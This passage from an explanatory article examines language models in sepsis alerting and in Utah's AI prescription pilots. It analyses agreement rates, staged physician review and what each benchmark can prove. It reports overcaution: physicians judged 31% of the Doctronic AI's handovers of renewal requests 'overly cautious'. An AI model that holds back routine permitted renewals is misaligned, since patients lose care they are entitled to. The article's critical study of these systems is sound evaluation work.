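The last row probably overstates the improvement. An alarm counted as correct if a patient with sepsis had severe sepsis anywhere in the top five, but it counted as false only if a patient without sepsis had severe sepsis ranked first. An alarm for a patient without sepsis would therefore not count as false if sepsis was ranked third. The second row doesn't have this problem because the simpler calculator has no ranking. In *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, Shashikumar and Nemati got nearly the same result using the simpler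 calculator with Llama-3 8B, a model about a sixth the size of Mixtral. In that test, 36.6% of alarms were correct.

Using the language model as a reader worked better than asking it for a diagnosis. When the researchers asked Mixtral whether patients with doubtful scores had sepsis, the system detected only 34.4% of septic patients in past records.

The hospital then put COMPOSER-LLM into live use. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (May 2026), a conference abstract, compares the 20 months before August 2024 with the eight months starting that month. Staff answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts from the older system and 18–22% from the new one. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not measure deaths.

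Dismissals may have fallen because the alerts improved or because staff had come to trust the system more. A change in the number of alerts also makes the result harder to interpret. According to the abstract, there were 2,539 alerts in the first period and 1,978 in the shorter second period, so the monthly number nearly doubled, from about 127 to 247. However, Boussina and colleagues had counted 235 a month for the older system, so alerts may have been counted differently in the two periods.

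### From a second opinion to a prescription

A language model can also check a clinician's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that did this in the background and warned clinicians of possible errors. In a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most errors remained even with the tool. And because clinicians could ignore its bad advice, the study is weak evidence of what would happen if a clinic acted on every output unchecked.

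Utah is testing AI programs that handle prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

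The first service, Doctronic, went live in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients pay $4, choose from about 190 medicines and answer a few questions. The service can renew a prescription but can't start a new drug or change a dose. Legion Health has a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines.

Nolla Health's pilot, approved in October, goes further because its AI may diagnose acne and choose the first treatment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may choose only low-risk creams and gels. The system must block or hand over patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. These hard stops apply however confident the model is.

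The pilots keep a named person accountable, as critics of deferring to AI demand. Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even if that physician never saw the case. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

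### What Doctronic's first results measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians employed by Doctronic reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals received approval from at least one physician.

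In selective classification terms, the answer rate was 72%. The selective risk was 9% if an error is a recommended renewal that the first physician would have held back, and 3% if it is one that both physicians would have held back. For every 100 requests, that is six or seven of the 72 recommended renewals under the first definition and about two under the second.

The 97% figure is lenient because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two physicians each approved 91% of requests at random, 99% of requests would have at least one approval. The 91% figure is more informative, though a request for more information doesn't prove that the renewal was wrong.

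Both figures also depend on what the AI asked, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information it had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, they could easily agree with an unsafe renewal.

The AI handed over the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and called 31% "overly cautious". Co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would raise the answer rate, but the 91% figure would no longer describe the system in use, because the newly approved requests would come from those the earlier version handed over as doubtful.

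Later figures suggest that the AI completes far fewer requests than it recommends for renewal. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that Doctronic gave the state, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, or under 26%. This share may not be comparable with the share recommended for renewal, since some patients may drop out before the AI makes a recommendation.

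After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the company had rated the cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

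In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the office to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state kept the pilot going, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) cited the pilot's safeguards, including a rule that the AI must pass complex cases and conflicting information to a physician. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

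### What each stage of review can establish

In the acne pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to the state's FAQ, however, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, a service needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops.

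If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the state could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3%. With no errors in 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. But the benchmarks allow some disagreement, and a service that barely passes provides much weaker evidence. The table applies the acne pilot's 95% benchmark to both of its review counts and adds the two stages the Utah Department of Commerce set for Legion. The last two columns give the highest disagreement rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

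| Pilot | Cases reviewed | Agreement required | Limit if it just passes | Limit with no disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, first stage | 100 | At least 95% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Acne, first two stages | 500 | At least 95% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Legion, first stage | 250 | Above 98% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Legion, second stage | 1,000 | Above 99% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Passing a benchmark of 95% agreement on 100 cases can't show that the true rate of agreement is at least 95%. A service with which physicians disagreed 8% of the time would still pass about 18% of the time. If it could be retested on another 100 cases after failing, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about a third.

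The limit on missed hard stops is weaker still, because few patients should trigger one. Suppose 10 of the first 500 acne patients are pregnant or have another reason for exclusion, and the system stops all 10. Its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. A computer can easily apply the rules, so the more likely failure is that a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy or the AI misunderstands the answer.

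Doctronic's contract originally allowed it to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one for each drug on its list. Most of the 250 could have been for a few common drugs, which would have left almost no evidence about the others. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. This is like moving from a marginal guarantee to a group-conditional one, and it likewise requires more data. If only renewals completed by the AI count, at most two groups could have qualified by September, when it had completed fewer than 600.

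### Staged review and a conformal guarantee

Staged review can itself provide a distribution-free guarantee. The limits in the table hold if physicians review a random sample of outputs from a fixed system, the cases are independent, and later patients come from the same population. The state would only need to choose a confidence level and calculate in advance how many disagreements to allow.

Learn then Test differs from Utah's benchmarks mainly in that it uses past cases to choose a confidence threshold. The benchmarks test a system whose hand-over rules are already set. If the system fails, the company has to change the rules or the model, then test the new version on fresh cases.

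Staged review has advantages over calibration on records. Physicians judge the system's own outputs for the patients it serves, so the results don't have to carry over from a calibration hospital to the clinic. In the first stage, they can also stop a wrong prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Because reviewers look at complete decisions, the method works as well for a conversation that ends in a prescription as for a single diagnosis.

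Its standard for a right answer, agreement with physician reviewers, is less secure, however. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, as the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial often did with flawed advice. A better test would have some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation. Even then, agreement would show only that the AI prescribes as physicians do, not that patients get better. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) calls for prospective studies that compare prescribing errors, adverse events and outcomes with those of ordinary care.

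The two approaches would work well together if a company calibrated a threshold on some of the reviewed cases and tested it on the rest, as a change control plan might require. Utah's published benchmarks don't require this. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction in live care, but only to screen the inputs of a small neural network, so it doesn't provide a coverage guarantee for a generative model's output either.

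After the early stages, the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases physicians still review. For Doctronic's second phase, Nonalgorithmic describes a review of the next 1,000 requests in each group, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. If no errors were found, reviewing all 1,000 would support an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate, while reviewing 10% of them would support a limit of only 3%.

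In Utah's acne pilot, severe adverse events must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and any such event returns the system to full physician review. This protects patients against dramatic failures that someone recognizes and reports, but a gradual rise in unsuitable prescriptions would show up only in the monthly sample.
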